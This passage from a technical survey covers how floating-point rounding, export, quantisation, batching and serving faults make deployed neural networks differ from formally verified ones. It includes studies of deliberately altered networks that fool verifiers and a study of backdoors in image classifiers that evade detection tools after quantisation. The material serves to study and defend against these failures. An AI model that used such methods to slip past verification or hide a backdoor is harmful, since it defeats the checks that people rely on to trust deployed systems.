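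Rounding can push a network's output outside its verified bounds. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, computed from left to right, is 1 in 64-bit floating point but 0 in 32-bit, where 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. A verifier that works in 64 bits obtains the interval [1, 1], which does not contain the 32-bit network's output of 0. If the 32-bit network does the subtraction first, it also gets 1. The result therefore depends on the number format and the order of operations, which the weights do not determine.

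### The first false proofs

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) were the first to show that rounding makes a complete verifier give false results. They used MIPVerify on ordinary trained networks with unaltered weights. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, then searched within the permitted radius for an image that the real software classified differently.

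They tried this on 32 images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 32 small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), using five implementations of the same network in the PyTorch library. Of 320 attempts, 82 succeeded, including at least one for every implementation on each dataset. The Winograd implementation, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the successes. Some attempts failed only because the verifier ran out of time.

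Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier with looser bounds. It verified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones, so the looser bounds protected it from this attack. It still gave false results when they chose the network's weights. Choosing the weights is a realistic threat if an organisation uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an outside supplier.

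They argue that verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 would not reliably fix the problem, because the error might not be smaller than the difference.

### Bounding every possible output

Some verifiers account for rounding, but mostly in their own calculations. They round each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so that the interval always contains the real-arithmetic result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this guarantee theoretical soundness and distinguish it from practical soundness, which requires the bounds to contain every output that the deployed network can produce.

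Let f(x) be the chosen class's lead over another class in the real-arithmetic network. Let r(x, E) be the set of values this lead can take in environment E, which includes the hardware, software, number format and order of operations. The set can have several members, because the order of operations sometimes changes between runs. The two goals are then:

- Theoretical: f(x′) ≥ 0 for every x′ within the radius.
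- Practical: z ≥ 0 for every z in r(x′, E), for every x′ within the radius that E can represent.

Szász and colleagues proved several results about the simplest case, a sum of fixed numbers. If the verifier adds the numbers in the same order and format as the deployed network, its interval contains the network's output, because at each step the network's rounded result lies between the verifier's rounded-down and rounded-up results.

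This guarantee no longer holds if the network can add numbers in a different order from the verifier. For example, both might add 1, 1 and 16,777,216 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. A verifier that adds the two 1s first needs no rounding, so its interval contains only 16,777,218. A network that starts from 16,777,216 loses each 1 to rounding and outputs 16,777,216, which is outside the interval.

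Adding the largest number first does not always give the lowest result, as that example might suggest. Starting with 16,777,216 and adding 1.25 three times gives 16,777,222, because each addition rounds up by 0.75. Adding the small numbers first gives 3.75 and then a total of 16,777,220. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the lowest or highest result is NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient method works for every case.

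They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. They altered an MNIST network so that it classified 98.11% of test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. A practically sound verifier should not certify such a network for any image. The table gives the results on 100 images, with the altered networks in order of difficulty for the verifiers.

| What changes the network's behaviour | Misbehaved in the environments tested | Configurations that missed it |
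|---|---|---|
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| 32-bit or 64-bit numbers | Whenever the format matched | 10 of 10 |

Each of the eight environments combined one of two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and a batch size of one or ten images. On the same GPU with the same library, the first network misbehaved when it received images one at a time but worked normally when it received ten at once.

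Every configuration failed at least two tests. The number-format failure is the most worrying, because the network reliably misbehaved and no verifier detected it. The hardest network never misbehaved in practice, but Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still reject it, because it is very difficult to list every order of operations that a complex system might use. They attribute the successes on the harder network to luck, because some verifiers used wider intervals or a different order. All these networks were deliberately altered, so the results do not show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network.

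### Lipschitz certificates

Murray investigated that question for a fast kind of incomplete verification that uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how quickly a function can change. Suppose the chosen class leads its rival by a margin of 2a − b + 0.5. At a = 1 and b = 0.5, the margin is 2. If the point (a, b) moves a straight-line distance d, the margin changes by at most √(2² + 1²) × d, or about 2.24d, so the Lipschitz constant L is about 2.24. Within a radius of 0.1, the margin can fall by at most 0.224, so it stays positive and the input is robust.

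In general, the certifier checks for each rival class that

margin > L × ε.

For a network with many layers, the check computes the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input, then multiplies these factors. The product usually overestimates the network's sensitivity, because successive layers seldom stretch the same change the most. The check takes milliseconds, and its program is small enough to verify.

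Tobler, Syeda and Murray verified a certifier in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025). It calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic involves no rounding. They noted that its answers are sound only if the network also runs in real arithmetic. The exaggerated constant might leave enough slack to cover the network's rounding errors, as CROWN's loose bounds did for the dimmed images.

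Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the three networks from the original evaluation, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). Murray searched for inputs very close to the boundary between two classes and found false certificates for all three networks, stopping at 30 per network. But the radii of these certificates were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which is too small to be of practical interest. The standard radii for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3.

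A second search, starting from ordinary test images at the standard radii, found no false certificates on the three networks. The search could have missed some, but there are probably few or none, because a false certificate requires rounding errors that exceed both the slack in the check and the overestimate in the Lipschitz constant. In ordinary 32-bit networks, these errors are very small.

But the certifier never checks how large the rounding errors are. Murray altered the networks to magnify rounding errors, by about a million times for MNIST, while changing the exact calculation very little. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. At least 204 certificates were false for Fashion MNIST (2.5%)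 and at least 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%).

A formally verified certifier with no known bug issued false certificates for ordinary photographs at the usual radius. Its theorem still holds because it applies to the network in real arithmetic.

### Adding a rounding term

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. Just above 16,777,216, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2 apart. A tiny change in the input can therefore make a result jump by 2, and no constant multiplied by a small enough distance can cover that jump. Murray instead keeps the constant for the real-arithmetic network and adds a separate allowance for rounding:

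computed margin > L × ε + E₁ + E₂.

E₁ limits the rounding error in the margin at the original input x, and E₂ limits it at every other input within the radius. The argument has three steps:

1. The software's margin at x differs from the exact margin by at most E₁.
2. Moving from x to any x′ within the radius reduces the exact margin by at most L × ε.
3. The software's margin at x′ differs from the exact margin there by at most E₂.

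Suppose the computed margin is 0.50 and L × ε is 0.40. If E₁ is 0.03 and E₂ is 0.04, the right-hand side is 0.47 and the input passes. If both errors could be as large as 0.06, it would be 0.52 and the input would fail, although the original check would have accepted it.

The certifier bounds the error one layer at a time. If the error entering a layer is at most D, the error leaving it is at most αD + β. The factor α is the most the layer can amplify an existing error, and β bounds the rounding errors the layer adds, which grow with the size of the numbers in the layer. The certifier also has to show that no number becomes too large for the floating-point format.

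The formula for new rounding errors holds for any order of addition. For a sum of n products it is

error ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (sum of the products' sizes),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers, leaving aside a tiny extra term for numbers close to zero. With the three numbers 1, 1 and 16,777,216, the limit is just over 3. The interval therefore runs from about 16,777,215 to 16,777,221 and contains both of the results that different orders produce. A verifier can avoid the difficult search for the worst order if it can afford bounds wide enough for all of them. Murray's machine-checked proof covers only left-to-right addition, though the standard textbook result behind it covers every order.

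The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified nothing on the altered networks. The price is that it also rejects some inputs that the real-arithmetic check accepts. Murray measured this on six networks, including one for particle-physics data (HIGGS) and two for handwritten characters (EMNIST):

| Network | Certified in real arithmetic | Certified with the rounding term | With extra measurements |
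|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic. This shows how large the numbers in each layer actually are and how far the 32-bit results differ from more accurate ones, so the certifier can use smaller error limits. CIFAR-10 loses much more than the others because its images have far more input values, which increases rounding errors, and because the allowance for input changes grows with the ratio of an image's overall size to the radius, which is about 200 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for EMNIST. The network's size does not explain the difference, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden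 layers.

Certification takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after a preparation step of up to about three minutes per network. The best available competitor, ERAN, also accounts for rounding in the deployed network, but its standard version certified almost nothing in 32-bit arithmetic on four of the five image networks. Murray's comparison is slightly indirect because ERAN uses a different measure of distance.

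The method does not yet work for the number formats that many large models use. With 16-bit numbers, neither Murray's certifier nor ERAN certified any inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values and the unit roundoff u is 2⁻¹¹, so the possible error in the first layer is larger than the quantities being added. Specialised chips often add 16-bit products into a 32-bit total, which is more accurate, but Murray's theory does not yet cover this.

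Murray proved the theory in Rocq, assuming some standard properties of matrices, but the certifier that produced these results is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Murray checked that its real-arithmetic part reproduces the outputs of the earlier verified certifier, and audited the rest by hand. Murray used AI tools to help write both the proof and the program.

The experiments also ran the networks in a simple NumPy program rather than in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. In 32-bit arithmetic, TensorFlow replaces extremely small results with zero, which the main theorem does not allow. Murray worked out how to extend the theory to cover this but has not machine-checked the extension.

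### Verifying the network's code

Another approach is to write the network as an ordinary program and give it to a software verifier, which reasons about the exact floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works. Its benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property to check and the expected verdict, "safe" or "unsafe".

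One of the small programs computes SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of functions that take more computation. Over the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, the program returns 0.9375 for 15 but about 0.93749994 for 15.00000286. The correct verdict is therefore "unsafe", although a proof over the real numbers would succeed.

Manino and colleagues ran eight verifiers with the settings their developers chose for the SV-COMP competition and allowed 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, 11% of the verdicts were correct and 3% were incorrect. The rest were inconclusive, mostly because a verifier ran out of time or memory or did not support a mathematical function.

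| Verifier | Correct | Wrongly "unsafe" | Wrongly "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 225 incorrect verdicts, 215 were false alarms, which waste time but do not give false assurance. The other ten, all from PeSCo, wrongly declared programs safe. Many false alarms came from mathematical functions whose code the verifier did not have. When Manino and colleagues supplied that code from the MUSL library, almost all of CBMC's and Pinaka's errors on those programs disappeared, but CPAChecker and PeSCo gave more verdicts, most of them wrong.

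Scale is a bigger obstacle for the verifiers than correctness. The average verifier solved 42% of the single-layer programs, but less than 10% of the programs in each category of complete networks. Only CBMC solved any programs in the two categories taken from an existing competition for network verifiers.

Some of the expected verdicts are more reliable than others. For 125 of the "safe" programs, Manino and colleagues had to rely on verifiers that assume real arithmetic. For the "unsafe" programs from the same source, they ran the known counterexamples on the C code, and 206 of 208 cases still failed as expected. This fits Murray's finding that rounding rarely matters in ordinary networks.

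A verifier can remain unsound for a long time without anyone noticing, as ESBMC did. Around 2022 and 2023, a mistake in its implementation of k-induction led it to declare many faulty programs in the benchmark safe. Its developers discovered this only after the release of an earlier NeuroCodeBench. The number of wrong verdicts then fell from 295 to zero. The 2025 version solved 231 programs correctly but gave ten wrong verdicts, and the 2026 version gave none but solved only 114. Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC, but they tested it unmodified.

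### Changing the arithmetic

Besides improving the verifier, engineers can change how the network calculates, so that its behaviour is easier to prove things about.

**Fixed order of operations.** If the software always adds numbers in the same order, a verifier can follow that order, and its intervals are then sound by the first result of Szász and colleagues. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that a GPU's circuits fix the order within the smallest blocks of a matrix multiplication, and software determines it above that level. Most software chooses the order by fixed rules, but some adds partial results as they arrive, so the order varies between runs.

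*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a case in which rewriting GPU programs to fix the order of operations reduced the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its fixed-order programs keep 95–98% of the usual speed on recent Nvidia GPUs.

Fixing the order of additions on one machine does not guarantee the same results on another. *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that the "deterministic mode" in most machine-learning software does not cover different types of hardware, which can add numbers in different orders and turn the same operation into different instructions. A proof that depends on the order would therefore have to be redone for each type of hardware.

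**Integer arithmetic.** Adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total doesn't overflow. Many networks already use 8-bit integers to save memory and power. The product of two such integers has a magnitude of at most 16,384, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of more than 130,000 products. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that integer networks on ARM processors give the same results whichever version of a routine the software selects. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) extends the idea to large models and gets bit-identical results on different hardware, using floating point only to prepare and check the model.

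Quantisation, which means storing or computing a network's numbers with fewer bits, produces a different network, so a proof about the original does not apply to it. In an example from *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021), a small network must output at least 2.7. For one input, it outputs 2.745 when computed with real numbers but about 2.69 with six binary digits after the point, which violates the requirement.

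The verifier must therefore examine the quantised network directly, and how hard this is depends on the specification. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard when the specification can refer to individual bits, whereas verifying a real-arithmetic network is in NP, a class of problems that most computer scientists believe to be easier. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that the quantised problem is also in NP for linear specifications, such as "this score is higher than that one". Robustness is usually specified this way. Verifying networks that use general floating-point arithmetic may be harder still.

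Integer arithmetic is probably the most practical choice for a small safety-critical network today, because common processors support it and its results don't depend on the order in which numbers are added. The verifier still has to model the rounding that occurs when the network scales results down between layers.

**Exact arithmetic.** A processor can also keep a running total wide enough to avoid rounding until the end of a sum, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. For 64-bit numbers, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* gives the necessary width as 2,098 bits for a sum and 4,288 for a sum of products. *CertiSum* (2026) lists several such methods, in software and in hardware. Because the final result of each sum is still rounded, a proof about the real-arithmetic network would still need a small allowance for error.

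Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026), in *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, propose removing even that allowance. Their software calculates the most significant digits first and stops when it has enough to make the next decision. For ReLU, for example, it often has to determine only whether a number is negative. In one image classifier, the first block of digits settled more than 92% of about 8.9 million comparisons.

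The slowest comparison needed 1,151 blocks. Most of the longest cases compared two exactly equal numbers, where no difference ever appears. If the method works at scale, a proof about the real-arithmetic network would apply directly to the deployed calculation. The method currently has considerable overhead in software, and Kushner and colleagues are still developing the hardware meant to make it fast enough for embedded devices.

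## From trained weights to the running service

Even if exact arithmetic eliminated rounding, the network in use could differ from the verified one. Engineers train a network in a framework such as PyTorch, and several other programs then process it before it answers a user. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting problem the implementation gap. Most verification papers prove a property of a translated copy of the network and implicitly assume that the original has it too.

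| Step | What happens | What can change the function |
|---|---|---|
| Export | A tool converts the trained program to a standard file format | Missing branches, different readings of an operation |
| Graph optimisation | Software merges or rewrites operations | Different rounding, mistakes in the rewriting |
| Quantisation | Software stores the weights with fewer bits | The weights themselves |
| Choice of routines | A compiler or library picks code for each operation | The order of additions, compiler bugs |
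| Batching | The server processes several requests together | Routines that depend on the batch size |
| Sampling | Software chooses each piece of the answer from the network's scores | Random choices, settings, faulty selection |

Cordeiro and colleagues list seven sources of non-determinism in this workflow. One is training, where random starting weights and a random order of examples lead to different final weights. The other six affect what the same weights compute: the order of floating-point operations, parallel execution, automatic choice of algorithms, run-time optimisations, rounding in mathematical libraries, and details of the low-level code. They cite one study in which repeating the training on different platforms changed accuracy by 2.9%, and another that found a 6% difference across a whole image-recognition pipeline, including the camera.

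### Export and ONNX

Most verifiers read networks in a format called ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). Let f be the trained network and f\* its ONNX version. For a precondition P and a postcondition Q, the verifier proves that, for every input x,

P(x) ⇒ Q(f\*(x)).

Extending this result to f requires further justification, such as showing that f and f\* agree on every permitted input. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion to ONNX as largely manual and unverified.

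A common export method is tracing, which runs the network on a sample input and records the operations. Suppose a program applies one set of layers to bright images and another to dark ones. If the sample is bright, the exported network will use the first set for every image. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) gives this loss of branches as one way a verified network can come to differ from the original.

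ONNX also has no formal semantics, meaning no exact mathematical definition of what each operation computes. Its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, only as an operation that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". For some other operations, it refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow. Two tools can therefore interpret the same file differently without either breaking a written rule. VNN-LIB, the usual language for stating the property to verify, has the same weakness. An ONNX working group has begun to write a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

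Software can misinterpret a network without reporting an error. Suppose a network gives two images the scores (1, 2) and (3, 4) for two classes, and its last step should add 10 to the first class. The correct results are (11, 2) and (13, 4), which put both images in the first class. If the software instead adds 10 to both of the first image's scores, the results are (11, 12) and (3, 4), which put both images in the second class. George and colleagues warn that a robustness certificate for the wrong version is still valid, but for a computation that nobody intended.

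The network also depends on code that resizes images, scales their values and interprets the output, and a proof about f\* does not cover any of these steps.

### Optimised graphs and automatic choices

Before running a network, software often merges neighbouring operations to save time. Suppose one layer multiplies an input of 4.56 by a weight of 1.23, and the next multiplies the result by 7.89. An optimiser can multiply the two constants in advance. With real numbers this makes no difference, but on a machine that keeps three significant digits it does:

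- Original: 1.23 × 4.56 rounds to 5.61, and 5.61 × 7.89 rounds to 44.3.
- Merged: 1.23 × 7.89 rounds to 9.70, and 9.70 × 4.56 rounds to 44.2.

How the software computes a single operation can matter much more. Softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. For scores of 100 and 99, a direct calculation fails because e¹⁰⁰ is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. Subtracting 100 from both scores first leaves the mathematical answer unchanged and gives probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. An ONNX file doesn't record which of these methods the software uses.

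Compilers also choose among algorithms automatically. For convolution on a GPU, the software may alternate between four methods, including the less accurate Winograd method that Jia and Rinard tested. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, PyTorch lets users fix this choice, but the program that normally runs ONNX files does not.

### Safety checks before and after quantisation

Like a proof, the result of a safety test done at full precision may not hold for the quantised network. *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) measured how quantisation affects backdoor detection tools. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels. Pandey and Ye planted one in image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for traffic signs, then ran five detection methods on each.

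At full precision, the methods detected the backdoor in 20% of cases, which would be two of the ten combinations of method and dataset. With 8-bit weights, they never detected it, though it still worked more than 99% of the time. With 4-bit weights, the Neural Cleanse method found the backdoor in the traffic-sign network but not in the CIFAR-10 network.

The fall to zero is small, because the methods made few detections to begin with. Surprisingly, the coarser 4-bit version reduced detections less. This may be because the 8-bit networks used special low-precision code, whereas the 4-bit test rounded the weights but still calculated in 32 bits. Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger by adjusting a pattern in many small steps, and low-precision code can interfere with that search.

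The experiment still shows that a detection tool validated at full precision can fail on the quantised network. An attacker can also prepare a model that behaves differently only after quantisation. Developers should therefore repeat their safety tests on the version they will serve. These results are about image classifiers, so they do not show how quantisation affects, for example, a language model's refusal of dangerous requests.

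### Why batch size can change an answer

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the sampling software chooses one. Even at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the token with the highest score, the same prompt often produces different answers on different runs.

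Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He, argues against the popular explanation that outputs vary because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in a different order on each run. The routines that language models normally use to produce answers have a fixed order for a given set of inputs. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time.

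A server processes requests together in groups called batches, which vary in size. With a large batch, the software can give each core whole sums to calculate, but with a small one it may split a single sum between cores to keep them all busy, which changes the order of additions.

Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Token A's score is the sum of 100 and seven copies of 0.4, and token B's score is 101.

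1. In a large batch, one core adds the numbers from left to right. Each time, 100.4 rounds back to 100, so A scores 100 and the model chooses B.
2. In a small batch, one core adds the first four numbers and gets 100. Another adds the last four and gets 1.6. Together they make 101.6, which rounds to 102, so the model chooses A.

A user cannot control how many other people are sending requests, so the result looks random even though the server follows fixed rules.

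Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

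A single different token can affect the rest of an answer, because the model bases each new token on the ones before it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers generated alone with answers generated in changing batches. The answers usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

### The cost of removing the variation

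Batch-invariant routines are slower because they give up some GPU optimisations. In Thinking Machines' test, a model with 8 billion parameters normally took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a better attention routine (attention is the operation that relates each token to earlier ones).

Estimates of how much batch-invariant code slows matrix multiplication vary widely. Thinking Machines reported a loss of about 20% compared with Nvidia's standard library. Gond and colleagues tested Thinking Machines' routines and found a 63% lower peak speed, 194 trillion operations per second instead of 527. They attribute the slowdown partly to newer hardware features that the routines did not use, so better engineering could recover some of the lost speed.

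Using deterministic routines only for the requests that need them does not help much if every request in a batch must run the same way. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once and got 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, all of them had to use the slower deterministic routines, and total throughput fell to about 415 tokens per second.

The LLM-42 system generates tokens with the fast routines and checks them afterwards. It recalculates recent tokens in fixed-size groups, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If a token differs, the system discards it and everything after it, then continues from the last match. Users see only checked tokens. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need determinism can skip the check.

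*CoRun* (2026) keeps the ordinary optimised routines but uses padding to control the size of the work they receive. It reports 15–324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference on three large models. *EigenAI* reports only about 1.8% more delay for its deterministic system, whose outputs stayed identical while other jobs ran on the same GPUs. These figures come from different models, machines and baselines, so they cannot be used to rank the two systems. They do suggest that the slowdowns in the first tests were not inevitable.

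### A proof of deterministic inference

Besides varying the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into chunks or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines determinism for the whole server. With the weights, software and hardware fixed, any two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for the sampler must receive the same logits, bit for bit, and the same tokens. If one answer is unfinished, it must match the beginning of the other.

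They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs. Three of the four configurations matched in every test on Llama 3.1 8B, but none did on Gemma 3 4B. The table shows how many pairs of logits were identical for Gemma. "Prompt or answer" compares reading a text in the prompt with generating the same text. FA3 and Triton are two versions of the attention routine.

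| System | Batch size | Prompt chunks | Prompt or answer | Reused text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

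A mismatch in the logits does not always change the chosen token, and Qin and colleagues do not treat every mismatch as a bug. But someone who relied on the name "deterministic mode" would be wrong about what the mode guarantees for this model.

Vosti, their own server, has a two-part proof. The first part, in Verus, covers the Rust code that schedules requests and stores intermediate results. It shows that a request's logits depend only on its own tokens, assuming that each GPU routine always gives the same result for the same logical input. For the second part, a separate analyser proves that assumption for the routines' source code by showing that they perform the same operations in the same order.

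Users still have to trust the compiler that turns this source code into GPU instructions, and the translation of the shared assumption between the two tools. The theorem also doesn't guarantee correct answers, since a server that always returned the same wrong logits, or never answered, would satisfy it. Vosti generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes.

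### Anthropic's serving faults

Ordinary software faults can do more harm than rounding. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic published a postmortem that blamed three faults in its infrastructure. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) gives the details:

| Fault | Hardware named | Models affected |
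|---|---|---|
| An error in routing by context window (how much text a model can consider) sent requests to the wrong servers | None | Sonnet 4, with 16% of requests affected in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| A server misconfiguration corrupted output while the model generated tokens | Google TPUs | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on 25–28 August, Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September |
| A bug in XLA, a compiler, affected the selection of tokens | Google TPUs | Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks |

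Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the Sonnet 4 fault from 5 August to 4 September, with a larger effect from 29 August. It also describes a fault, apparently the compiler bug, that affected some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests between 26 August and 5 September, and later adds Opus 3 to the affected models.

The compiler bug involved top-k selection, which keeps only the tokens with the highest scores before the sampler chooses one. A network could calculate every score correctly and the user could still get a poor answer, so no proof about the weights would have ruled this out. CompCert's theorem excludes this kind of error for C programs.

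Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the faults promptly, and the company identified them only after many user reports, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The symptoms varied between models and between the three types of hardware that run Claude (TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips). Average scores can also hide such faults. If 16% of requests are affected and a tenth of those answers become wrong, the overall score falls by only 1.6 percentage points. A test run only on unaffected servers will show no change.

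Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them in more places. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. His criticism seems fair for the compiler bug, because comparing the selected tokens with a simple sort of the scores would test the faulty step directly, whereas a general evaluation can detect the fault only if enough answers get worse.

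Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had similar problems in 2026 even though the models and the software serving them were working normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. It reversed this on 7 April.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful.
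- On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

In the last two cases, the network received different text than it otherwise would have. The short-answer instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

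The deletion bug also got past code reviews and automated tests. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code. Its testers had been evaluating a somewhat different product from the one customers used, though both relied on the same models.

### Checking which model answered

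Normal variation also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a service runs the weights it names. They can run the same weights privately and compare answers, but in Thinking Machines' experiment the most common answer appeared only 78 times in 1,000. A test that required this exact answer would have rejected the correct model 92.2% of the time. A test that compared only the first 102 tokens would have accepted it every time, but a quantised copy might easily produce the same opening.

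A tester could instead compare how often each answer appears. Suppose the genuine service returns "New York City" 0.8% of the time, as in that experiment. A sample of 100 independent answers would not include that answer about 45% of the time, so its absence would be very weak evidence of a different model. The rate can also change with the load on the server.

If inference were deterministic, a tester who could reproduce the provider's software and hardware could check whether the service's outputs exactly match the verified model's. A match would still cover only the prompts tried, and a mismatch could come from a hidden instruction, as in Claude Code, rather than from different weights.

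### TorchLean

TorchLean attempts to avoid separate versions of a network for execution and verification. A user defines the network once in Lean, and TorchLean turns it into a graph of operations with exact definitions. Users run the network, train it and prove things about it with this same graph. They can interpret the graph's numbers as real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals.

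George and colleagues proved several results about these graphs:

- Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight should change in training, gives the correct derivatives over the real numbers if the rule for each operation is correct.
- Interval bounds for a core set of operations contain the true results.
- A bit-by-bit model of basic 32-bit arithmetic agrees with a simpler model of rounding, as long as no number overflows or becomes invalid.

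Fast execution still relies on unproved code. TorchLean can call GPU routines written in CUDA (Nvidia's programming system) and routines from Nvidia's matrix library, cuBLAS. It is an explicit assumption, which developers can test, that these routines match the definitions in Lean. This assumption covers the order of additions, memory layout and choice of routine, so most of the implementation gap on a GPU remains.

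Avoiding these routines is impractical for large networks. In one step of designing a controller, the ordinary Python version took about 0.015 seconds, while TorchLean's exact model of 32-bit arithmetic took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long.

TorchLean's own verification methods are also weaker than specialised ones. On 30 properties of a small MNIST network, the best of them proved six, while the external verifier α-CROWN reported 13. The external results count as TorchLean theorems only after Lean has checked them. George and colleagues describe the six as verified by Lean, but the benchmark used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which Lean's kernel cannot reason about. That description is therefore too strong unless users also trust the floating-point arithmetic.

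Vosti's analyser works on the source code of real GPU routines, so it covers part of what TorchLean assumes. But it proves only that the routines' results do not depend on the batch or on how the server stores its data. Connecting the two approaches would require a proof that the routines also compute the operations TorchLean defines, to within a known rounding error.

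## What can be stated and proved about trained weights

Even if a deployed network matched the verified one bit for bit, its safety would depend on which properties people had managed to state and prove. For ordinary software, a proof can follow the chain from a specification through source code to a binary. A trained network has only part of that chain:

| Link in the software chain | Counterpart for a trained network |
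|---|---|
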